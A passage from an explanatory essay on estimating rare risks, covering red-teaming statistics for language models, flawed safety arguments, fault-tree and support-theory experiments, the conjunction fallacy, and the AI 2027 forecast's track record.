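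If the second group had resembled the first, the rule of three would have put each person's chance of success below 3/183, or 1.6 percent. At that limit, we would expect five or six successes among 339 people, so four is not surprising. The comparison is rough because both the filter and the rules had changed. Still, a low success rate per attacker isn't very reassuring when thousands of people can try and anyone who succeeds can publish the method.

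*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) tries to make red teaming more systematic. A program searches for attacks to fill a grid, with kinds of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other. Empty cells show where the search has found nothing so far. This is better than collecting many similar attacks, but the grid has no cell for a style of attack that its designers did not include.

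Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to predict the worst behavior in a much larger number of requests. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each request, then extrapolated from how the highest probabilities grew as they added requests. Their forecasts held up for up to 1,000 times more requests than they had tested. This method improves on the rule of three, which treats all requests alike. But like that rule, it assumes that later requests will be of the same kind as those in the test.

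It is difficult to anticipate the full range of requests a general-purpose model will receive. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing standards for managing AI risks mainly address narrow systems. A designer can list the uses of a system that only reads X-rays, but not those of a model that writes code, gives advice and operates other software.

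### When the analysis is wrong

A list can be incomplete, and so can the reasoning about it. Ord and colleagues argue that a report which puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has only given the probability *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is about one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The reader should therefore put the probability of catastrophe at about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small, and would have made almost no difference to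 a figure of 10 percent.

Serious flaws are much more common than one in a billion. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A flaw can be in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the age of the Earth because nobody knew about radioactive heating, and NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

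The main example is the fear that a particle accelerator could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the probability below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the calculated risk.

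The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions in space. But people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so its survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this five years after the accelerator started running.

The weakest point in Ord and colleagues' argument is the probability of catastrophe if the analysis is flawed. A mistake in a proof that something is safe doesn't make it dangerous. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the accelerator analysis, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original limit. If the reader in the example thinks catastrophe has a one in a million chance when the report is flawed, the total risk is two in a billion, just twice the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of catastrophe given a flaw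 is the hardest to estimate, but they thought it would be too bold to put it below 0.15 percent for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, without further argument.

They also answer two objections. The first is that their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. The second is that their own argument may be flawed. Even if there is a 90 percent chance that it is, and the report's estimate of one in a billion is right in that case, the remaining 10 percent brings the total risk to about one in ten million, 100 times the report's figure.

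The argument is strongest against extremely small numbers. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of the reasoning behind such a figure. General Electric's estimate of a one in 400 trillion chance of a failed emergency shutdown has the same problem, because it left almost no room for a common cause of failure that the engineers had missed.

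A second argument helps if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists assessing the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black hole would evaporate. They added that if one did not, it would probably keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars showed that such black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the second adds little if both depend on the same mistaken theory.

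### Working with an incomplete list

The simplest remedy is a residual category, an entry for everything not on the list. Kaplan and Garrick proposed one in reply to critics of the Reactor Safety Study. If the listed accidents have a probability of 1 in 20,000 per year and the analyst thinks the unlisted ones add the same amount, the total becomes 1 in 10,000. This at least keeps the analyst from assigning the unlisted accidents a probability of zero. But someone has to choose the number, and people tend to underestimate what a list omits. The rule of three shows that a record with no accidents can't justify a very small number either. The entry also doesn't help an engineer decide what to repair.

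Another approach is to change how people look for scenarios. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed with colleagues, the analyst starts from what the system has to control, not from parts that might break. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information they receive. For every control action, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous to:

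- leave it out
- carry it out
- do it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stop it too soon or continue it too long

The analyst then looks for reasons why a controller might do each of these things.

STPA suits Three Mile Island well. One control action was to supply emergency cooling water, and stopping it too soon was dangerous. The analyst would have asked why operators might do that, and a misleading instrument is an obvious answer. No part has to break for this scenario to make the list. STPA would have helped less at Fukushima, where the engineers already knew about the danger but disputed how likely a large wave was, because the method doesn't produce probabilities. The analyst can also still leave a controller or a hazard out of the diagram.

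Eliminative argumentation applies a similar search to the safety argument itself. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed the method at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. People list "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt the argument, and gain confidence in it with each one they eliminate. For example, someone might argue that a chlorine valve won't leak because it has passed ten inspections. The claim might be false because the valve has a crack. The evidence might be bad because the inspector skipped some visits. Or the evidence might be good but insufficient because all the inspections took place in summer.

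Searching for defeaters, the flaws that make an argument unsound, is a direct response to Ord and colleagues. They recommend a similar method, in which one team estimates the risk, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each criticizes the other in turn. But a list of defeaters can also be incomplete, and it will omit lithium-7 if nobody wonders about it. The method works best when the people looking for defeaters have different training from those who built the argument and some reason to want to find a mistake.

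Defense in depth relies less on foresight than a list of failure scenarios does. Engineers put several barriers between a fault and the harm, so a later barrier may work even if nobody predicted why the earlier ones would fail. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked regardless of why the core had melted. Having several barriers also gives engineers a chance to study individual failures before an accident happens. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a probability of 1 in 100, its probability is 1 in a million. Over 10,000 trials, the accident has about a 1 percent chance of happening, but each of the three failures will have happened about 100 times.

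The protection that several barriers provide depends on their being independent. The fire at Browns Ferry damaged several barriers at once, partly because the plant had broken the rules for keeping cables apart, and the tsunami at Fukushima flooded both the main and backup equipment. Lewis and colleagues recommended dealing directly with events that can defeat many barriers at once, such as fires, floods, earthquakes and acts of violence. Their list of eight is short enough for engineers to check each entry against every barrier. An intelligent attacker is the hardest of these to plan for, because the attacker can also study the barriers and look for a weakness they share.

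## Why splitting a risk into parts changes its estimated probability

A residual category helps only if people give it a reasonable probability, and experiments since the 1970s have found that they usually make it too small. More generally, people's estimates of a risk depend on how finely its description is divided. Psychologists use the term "unpacking" for replacing a general description of an event, such as "the shed leaks chlorine", with a list of its particular forms, such as "the valve leaks, the hose splits or a truck hits the tank". If the list covers every form, the two descriptions have the same probability, but people often give the list a higher one.

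### A car that fails to start

In the best-known experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree for a car that won't start leaves something out (*Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the instructions and the main results.

The full tree had six named branches, each listing specific causes. The battery branch, for example, included lights left on and a package on the front seat of a 1974 model, which could slowly drain the battery. A seventh branch was "All Other Problems", and the instructions warned that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. College students imagined 100 times when a car's failure to start delayed a trip by at least a minute, and divided them among the branches.

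One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. If the people in those two groups had allowed for the missing branches, they would have moved those branches' share to "other".

| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Without starting, ignition and mischief (29 people) | Without battery, fuel and engine (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | removed |
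| Starting system | 19.5% | removed | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | removed | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1% | removed | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| "Other" with a full allowance for the missing branches | | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Removing the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have moved 39 percentage points to "other", but only about 6 moved. In the last column, about 15 of 53 points moved.

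The students whose tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches answered almost as if those problems did not exist. If we delete the three branches from the full tree and scale up the rest to total 100 percent, the battery gets 43.2 percent and "other" gets 12.8 percent. The students' averages were 43.2 and 14.0 percent.

The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the full tree assigned 6.0 percent to "other". With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed, that figure should have risen to 44.1 percent, but it rose only to 21.5 percent. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics made about 40 percent of the necessary adjustment and the students about 16 percent. But there were only 13 mechanics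 in one group and 16 in the other, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

The results show that people's answers depend on the diagram, but they can't show which diagram gives the most accurate answers, because nobody in the experiment knew how often each problem really occurs.

In a second study, people who saw a pruned tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. This matters more for safety than the first result, because someone who underestimates the total may decide that no repair is necessary, whereas someone who misjudges the shares may repair the wrong part.

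Fischhoff and colleagues also split one branch into two. People attributed more of the delays to the two halves combined than to the undivided branch. Adding detail within the branches had only small effects. Whoever draws the tree can therefore make a problem look more important by splitting its branch in two.

### Why people overlook the missing branches

Slovic and colleagues explain the result by availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. "Ignition system" brings bad spark plugs to mind, while "all other problems" brings little. *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, by Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), supports this explanation with a study of experienced hospitality managers, who also underestimated the "other" category when they judged problems in their own business.

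Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, pointed to ambiguous categories instead. If the ignition branch is missing, a driver who thinks of a bad wire between the battery and the coil can reasonably file it under "battery". Estimates for the named branches then rise because people have redefined them, even though nobody has forgotten anything. If this is the whole explanation, the low figure for "other" is harmless, at least for estimating the total.

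Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested both explanations and a third, credibility. Readers may assume that whoever drew the diagram included the main causes, and so reasonably assign a low probability to "other". To separate the explanations, they varied the cover story's credibility and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

People may also start from equal shares and adjust too little. An equal share is about 14 percent with seven branches and 25 percent with four, so "other" should grow somewhat when the tree shrinks, as it did. Equal shares also explain why a branch's total share rises when someone splits it in two. But they don't explain all the results. The students gave the battery almost four times as much as the engine, so they were using what they knew about cars. The pruned tree also lowered their estimates of how often a car fails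 to start, which didn't require dividing up 100 delays. Ambiguous categories don't easily explain that result either, because moving a bad wire from one branch to another leaves the total unchanged. Availability does, since people who think of fewer causes will expect fewer failures.

Availability can mean how many examples people recall or how easily they recall them. Ofir (2000), in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, separated the two by asking some people to think of more reasons for failure than others. Those who came up with fewer reasons assigned more probability to the "other" category. People found it hard to think of many reasons and took the difficulty as a sign that such problems were rare.

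This held mainly for people who knew little about the subject. Those who knew more relied on the reasons they had recalled. A pruned tree also biased them less, though they still didn't adjust for it completely. A facilitator who wants people to take omissions seriously might therefore ask a novice for two missing causes and an expert for ten. Asking the novice for ten could make the omissions seem less important.

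### Support theory

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of these effects. In the standard theory of probability, an event has one probability however anyone describes it. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, attach judged probability to the description instead. Each description A has some support, written s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person has for it. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is:

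P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Suppose a manager's evidence gives "a leak this year" a support of 2 and "no leak this year" a support of 8. The judged probability of a leak is 2/(2 + 8), or 20 percent. Someone then asks about "a leak from the valve, the hose or a collision". The manager had not thought about the hose, so support for a leak rises to 3. The judged probability rises to 3/(3 + 8), or 27 percent, although nothing at the shed has changed.

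Unpacking the alternative to a hypothesis makes the hypothesis seem less likely, and defense lawyers can use this effect. In an experiment with a fictional murder trial, guilty verdicts dropped sharply when the defense described how one other person could have committed the crime. Naming two or three others helped the defendant little more than naming one, so a longer list doesn't necessarily have a larger effect.

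The theory's main assumption is about how the support for a whole relates to the support for its parts. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, illustrate it with homicide, which a victim suffers at the hands of either an acquaintance or a stranger:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

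Spelling out the two possibilities can add support, because it reminds people of a possibility they had overlooked or makes one more prominent. Judging them separately can add still more. In the original version of the theory, the support for the spelled-out list equaled the sum on the right. Rottenstreich and Tversky relaxed this requirement in 1997, after finding that the list's support could be lower than the sum.

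Koehler and colleagues tested the theory on 115 students and staff at Stanford University. Participants read about college students who each majored in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. The only clue to a student's major was one course the student had taken. Participants judged the probability of each major separately, with the questions mixed up so that they wouldn't think to make their answers add up. The four probabilities for each student should have totaled 1. They totaled more for all but seven participants.

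The statistics course illustrates how this happens. A separate group rated how closely the course was related to each major on a scale from 0 to 10, giving economics 8.73, political science 6.22, psychology 7.33 and sociology 6.76. We can use these ratings as measures of support. If "not economics" received all the support of the other three majors, the probability of economics would be 8.73 / (8.73 + 20.31), or 0.30. Calculated the same way, the probabilities of the four majors would total 1.

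But "not economics" is as vague as "all other problems". Suppose, for illustration, that it receives half the support of the majors it contains. The probability of economics becomes 8.73 / (8.73 + 10.16), or 0.46. The same calculation gives 0.35 for political science, 0.40 for psychology and 0.38 for sociology. The four probabilities add up to about 1.6.

The excess was larger for courses that fit all four majors, such as statistics, than for courses that fit none of them well, such as French literature. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. The effect can mislead accident investigators. Suppose chlorine has leaked, there are four possible causes, and the investigators learn that the plant skimped on maintenance. Each cause may now look more plausible, but their probabilities can't all go up, because only one of them produced the leak.

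Before an accident, poor maintenance can make both a leaking valve and a split hose more likely in the coming year. If an analyst learns of it, they should raise both estimates. The estimates must add up to a fixed total only when the possibilities compete to explain something that has already happened, or when they include the possibility that nothing happens.

Tversky and Koehler found that the probabilities people give an event and its opposite add up to 1, as their formula implies. The total exceeds 1 only when people judge three or more possibilities one at a time. Almost everyone's answers add up when there are only two possibilities, so an expert who gives a leak 20 percent and no leak 80 percent could still exceed 1 when judging more possibilities separately.

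Professionals make the same mistake in their own fields. Koehler and colleagues report that other researchers have found physicians and options traders giving probabilities that add up to more than 1.

### When a list lowers the estimate

Unpacking a risk into examples doesn't always raise its estimated probability. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004) found in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* that listing typical examples had no effect on the estimate, while listing atypical ones lowered it. In related research, students thought "death from a natural cause" more likely than "death from asthma, the flu or some other natural cause", although the two phrases mean the same thing.

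A likely reason is that people judge the category mainly by the examples in front of them. "Natural cause" suggests heart disease and cancer, but if the question mentions asthma and the flu, people seem to think of those instead. Support theory in its original form can't explain this, because it assumes that spelling out examples never reduces support.

Much of the apparent conflict between this result and the earlier experiments comes from a difference in what people were asked. In Koehler and colleagues' experiment, people estimated each part separately and someone else added up the numbers, whereas in Sloman and colleagues' experiments, people read a list and gave one number for the whole. There is strong evidence that separate estimates of the parts add up to too much. Evidence that merely mentioning the parts raises a single estimate is mixed, since several experiments found a rise and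 others found no change or a fall.

Probabilities judged separately for each part can also add up to too little. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, in *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, found conditions under which the total is less than 1, and they trace both totals that are too low and totals that are too high to the evidence people bring to mind. For example, someone asked which of two obscure chemicals freezes at the higher temperature may have no evidence for either answer and call each unlikely, though one must be true.

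These findings suggest that illustrating a danger with unlikely examples can make it seem less probable. Suppose a safety officer wants a town to take chlorine leaks seriously and lists the possible causes as "an earthquake, a plane crash and other accidents". The audience may conclude that leaks are rare and lower its estimate. "A worn valve, a split hose and other accidents" would be less likely to have this effect, because those are more likely causes. Asking for a separate probability for each unlikely cause would raise the total estimate more reliably, but that total may then be too high.

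### Scenario exercises

Planners often ask experts to imagine how various futures might come about. This is meant to correct narrow thinking, but it also makes those futures easier to imagine. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, from a book on intelligence analysis that Richards Heuer wrote for the Central Intelligence Agency, warns that constructing a detailed scenario can itself affect how probable the event seems. Its historical example is Vietnam, where American leaders easily recalled the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea, and these precedents strongly influenced what they expected to happen.

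Public discussion can have the same effect. Slovic and colleagues describe how, in the 1970s, researchers working on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, drew attention to a remote risk of contamination. The public at first praised them for acting responsibly. As people imagined more frightening scenarios, many forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

In one experiment, 32 men with experience in planning searches judged where a fictional lost person might be. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area gave a higher probability to the person being outside it than those who first considered scenarios inside it. In a real search, planners could send searchers to the wrong place by giving the ways out too much weight or by never considering them.

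The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this effect in political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to work through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, including the possible separation of Quebec. Afterward, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1. The effect was stronger among experts who draw on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally the better forecasters. Their willingness to consider alternatives usually helped them, but here it seems to have led them to assign some probability to too many scenarios.

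Scaling such estimates down until they add up to 100 percent may not be enough to correct them. Suppose an expert gives Canada's status quo an 80 percent chance of continuing, a looser federation 15 percent and a breakup 5 percent. After a scenario exercise, the expert's figures are 70, 35 and 25 percent, which total 130. Dividing each by 1.3 gives about 54, 27 and 19 percent, so the probability of a breakup is still nearly four times what it was. Unless the exercise taught the expert something about Canada, the increase is unjustified.

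### Correction or error?

When the parts add up to more than the whole, at least one of the estimates is wrong, but we can't tell which from the arithmetic. Suppose a manager puts the chance of a chlorine leak next year at 5 percent. She then considers each cause separately and gives the valve 4 percent, the hose 3 percent and a collision 2 percent. These add up to 9 percent, if we ignore the small chance of two leaks in a year. She may have forgotten the hose the first time, or she may have overestimated every cause when she considered it alone.

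Records from similar waterworks can settle whether the list improved her estimate. If 50 of them ran for ten years and had 45 leaks in total, the rate was 9 percent per waterworks per year, so the list corrected for what she had neglected. If they had 25 leaks, the rate was 5 percent and the list made her estimate less accurate.

If there are no records, someone can ask her what changed her mind. If she remembers that the staff replace hoses only after they split, she has a reason for the higher number. If she had all three causes in mind from the start and can't point to anything new, the rise probably comes from the wording of the question. People are more likely to overlook a cause when a risk crosses several specialties. An engineer asked about "a leak" may think of valves and forget the road beside the shed.

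A long list of remote causes is more likely to make the total estimate too high than too low, especially when people answer in whole percentages. Someone who considers 30 very unlikely causes and doesn't want to rule any out has to give each at least 1 percent. Even at 1 percent each, the causes contribute up to 30 percent in total. If each really has a 1 in 10,000 chance, they contribute at most 0.3 percent.

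Splitting a risk helps most when people know more about the parts than about the whole, as Rasmussen's team did with reactors. But splitting can also replace a familiar question with several unfamiliar ones. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, a study of when conclusions built from smaller judgments are more accurate than direct ones, warns that splitting a problem can make the conclusions worse if it makes the problem conceptually more complicated.

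Asking for frequencies instead of probabilities can reduce the error. Tversky and Koehler found that it narrows the gap between the sum of people's estimates for the parts and their estimate for the whole. The manager could therefore estimate how many of 1,000 similar waterworks will have a leak from a hose next year. She could then also answer "one", or 0.1%, which is too small to express as a whole percentage.

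It also helps to ask one group about the whole risk and another about its parts, so that neither group's answers influence the other's. Suppose the first group estimates 5 percent and the second 9 percent, and the town will accept a risk of up to 7 percent. The shed then passes or fails depending on how the question is asked, so the town should look for leak records from similar plants before it decides.

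## Why a detailed story seems more likely than it is

Adding an entry to a list and adding a detail to a story have opposite effects on probability. "The valve leaks or the hose splits" is at least as likely as "the valve leaks" because it covers more possibilities. "The valve leaks because frost has cracked it" is at most as likely, since it excludes leaks with other causes. But people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely. Psychologists call the error of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone the conjunction fallacy.

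### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known example is about an invented woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85 percent of the students chose it.

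Tversky and Kahneman think people judge how well each statement fits their picture of Linda. "Bank teller" fits badly, and adding "feminist" improves the match. Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When doctoral students in decision science with advanced courses in probability ranked eight statements about an invented person, about 85 percent made the mistake. When other graduate students with statistics courses rated the two Linda statements directly, 36 percent did. Physicians made the same mistake about medicine. They ranked the likely symptoms of patients, such as a woman with a blood clot in her lung, and on average 91 percent ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone.

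The experiment most relevant to risk analysis took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. Participants chose from nine probability categories, from less than 0.01 percent to 50 percent or more. The forecasters also estimated the probability of a fall in oil consumption, and 245 students estimated the probability of a flood.

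| Outcome | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| U.S. oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

These averages are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few high answers. The forecasters judged the invasion and the break together to be more than three times as likely as the break alone.

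Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a diplomatic break would be *if* the Soviets invaded, and that this higher number raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Suppose an invasion has a 1 percent chance, and a break would follow 20 percent of the time. The chance of both is 0.2 percent, but an analyst who starts from 20 percent and adjusts too little will end up well above that.

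As with unpacking, the experiment doesn't show which number is wrong. The forecasters who judged the break alone may have forgotten about Poland, in which case 0.14 percent was too low. Or the story may merely have sounded convincing, and 0.47 percent was too high.

### What does "probable" mean?

*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that most people answer the Linda question sensibly but don't take "probable" in its mathematical sense. In everyday speech, the word can mean plausible or believable. Listeners also assume that a speaker provides information for a reason. Linda's history is irrelevant to the mathematical question, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so people look for a meaning of "probable" that makes her history relevant.

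To test how people understand the word "probability" in the Linda problem, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 18 students in Munich to explain it to an imaginary person with limited German. Only 7 of their 39 explanations were mathematical. In another experiment, some students first rated how typical Linda was of each group. This gave her description a purpose and made it unlikely that the next question, about probability, was also about typicality. The share who made the mistake fell from 88 to 59 percent, and from 82 to 27 percent among students who were thinking aloud.

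Asking for frequencies had an even larger effect. When Hertwig and Gigerenzer described 200 women like Linda and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, only 3 of 23 students made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in 1983 with a question about men who'd had heart attacks. They argued that mentioning a number of people helps the reader see that one group is part of the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the word "probability" was the main problem. When they kept the 200 women but asked for probabilities, 67 percent made the mistake. When they removed the number but still asked "how many", only 16 percent did. These results favor Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation, though they attribute part of the improvement to asking for estimates instead of rankings.

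Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated their test with 1,032 people recruited online. Each participant answered only one version of the question. On average, those asked how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers said 9.9, while those asked about "bank tellers and feminists" said 18.8. One objection was that readers might take this phrase to include everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, but the wording "bank tellers and are feminists", which is harder to misread, gave almost the same average, 19.6.

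The effect did not appear for a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family. Participants estimated that 18.4 out of 100 people like him were Republicans and 15.2 were both Republicans and artists, possibly because the added detail fit him less well. They thought 58 out of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 out of 100 people like James were artists.

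Much of the conflict between these results comes from whether participants saw both versions. Hertwig and Gigerenzer's students could compare the two groups of women, whereas each participant in the replication saw only one. Hertwig and Gigerenzer found the same difference when they asked about 2,000 words from a novel. Students who judged only one kind of word estimated, on average, that 425 were seven-letter words ending in "ing" and 212 were seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter, although every word that fits the first description also fits the second. Students who judged both kinds estimated 282 and 457. Hertwig and Gigerenzer conclude that researchers should be very cautious about comparing answers from separate groups of participants, while Tversky and Kahneman reply that such comparisons may be closer to everyday life.

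Tversky and Kahneman's side of this argument is more convincing for forecasts. Readers of a scenario about the future rarely have the plain version beside it. The forecasters in Istanbul also chose percentages, so a loose everyday meaning of "probable" explains their answers less convincingly than it explains the students'. But the mistake is easier to prevent than the first Linda results suggest. *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment* reports that even mild incentives made it less common, and that it became much rarer when people could consult others, particularly in groups of three.

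### Imagining an outcome

A story can make an event seem more likely even if it adds no details to the question. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect. Explaining the outcome as well as imagining it made no further difference.

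Derek Koehler reviewed experiments of this kind in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and concluded that people who explain or imagine a possibility become more confident that it is true. To do the task, they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, which draws their attention away from the alternatives. An engineer who has to explain how a chlorine valve might fail in January will look for frost and worn seals, and may overlook the nine winters when it didn't leak.

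Explaining how an outcome could come about makes it seem more likely, even to people who know it is invented. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe an experiment in which people read psychiatric patients' case histories and explained why a patient might later have committed suicide or contributed to the Peace Corps. They came to think the event more likely, though they knew it was hypothetical. Hirt and Markman found that explaining a second outcome reduces this bias, but only if that outcome is plausible. It need not be the opposite of the first. People who explained a plausible second outcome went on to consider others that nobody had asked them to explain.

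The effect can also work in reverse. Hirt and Markman, citing 1985 research by Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and others, write that people judge outcomes to be relatively unlikely when they find them hard to imagine. This is a problem for an argument from capability, which doesn't specify how the harm would happen. A reader who tries and fails to picture a route to the harm may take that failure as a sign of safety. But harm can come by a route no one pictured, just as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did not foresee the lithium-7 reactions that took place in it.

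### Burdensome details

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applied this research to predictions about the future in *Burdensome Details* (2007). He cites an experiment in which 68 percent of people thought President Ronald Reagan was more likely to support unwed mothers *and* cut federal support to local governments than to support unwed mothers. He advises treating every added detail as a burden that needs its own evidence. In a companion post, *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers how many details their favorite futurist adds to a prediction.

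Suppose a story about the chlorine shed has five details, and each has an 80 percent chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The probability of the whole story falls with each detail:

0.80 → 0.64 → 0.51 → 0.41 → 0.33

Every detail sounds like a safe bet, but the story is wrong two times out of three.

The people who live near the shed care about whether chlorine reaches them, however it escapes. Suppose there are twenty stories in which it does, each with a 2 percent chance, and at most one of them can happen. The chance that chlorine reaches the neighbors is then 20 × 0.02, or 40 percent. A critic who dismisses one of the stories as very unlikely is right, but this shows little about the overall danger. Even proving that story impossible would only lower the chance from 40 to about 39 percent.

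The 40 percent figure is only as accurate as the separate estimates behind it, and the unpacking experiments suggest that such estimates tend to be too high.

Yudkowsky's warning therefore applies to someone who claims that a particular story will come true, but not to someone who tells it as one example of a broader danger. The Alignment Forum's summary of the idea, also called *Burdensome Details*, similarly says that details about which a theory makes no claim "can be summed over". If a forecaster predicts only that chlorine will reach the neighbors, all twenty stories contribute to the probability that the prediction is right.

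### A detailed forecast: AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the scenario, AI fully automates the work of programmers and then becomes superintelligent, or far more capable than any human, all during 2027.

In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, explain that they included the detail to make "concrete, falsifiable predictions" they could later compare with events, as an additional way to forecast the speed of AI progress. In *Introducing AI 2027*, their co-author Scott Alexander points to a scenario Kokotajlo had written four years earlier, and says a reader who missed the date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". This is some evidence that Kokotajlo is good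 at writing scenarios, but it is a single example, and people are more likely to mention an old forecast that did well.

Some of the criticism came from inside the project. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-authored the project's timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman AI programmers would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected. A story has to give each event a single date, which hides how much the forecasters disagree.

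In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, on the measures they could quantify. At that rate, changes predicted to take 12 months would take about 18. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave higher figures, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports a mean of 75 percent across individual predictions. If progress continued at 65 percent, the jump to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The AI Futures Project later conceded that it had overestimated how much AI was speeding up work in early 2025.

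In April 2026, the compiler of *AI 2027 Tracker* sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead of schedule | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Emerging | 13 |
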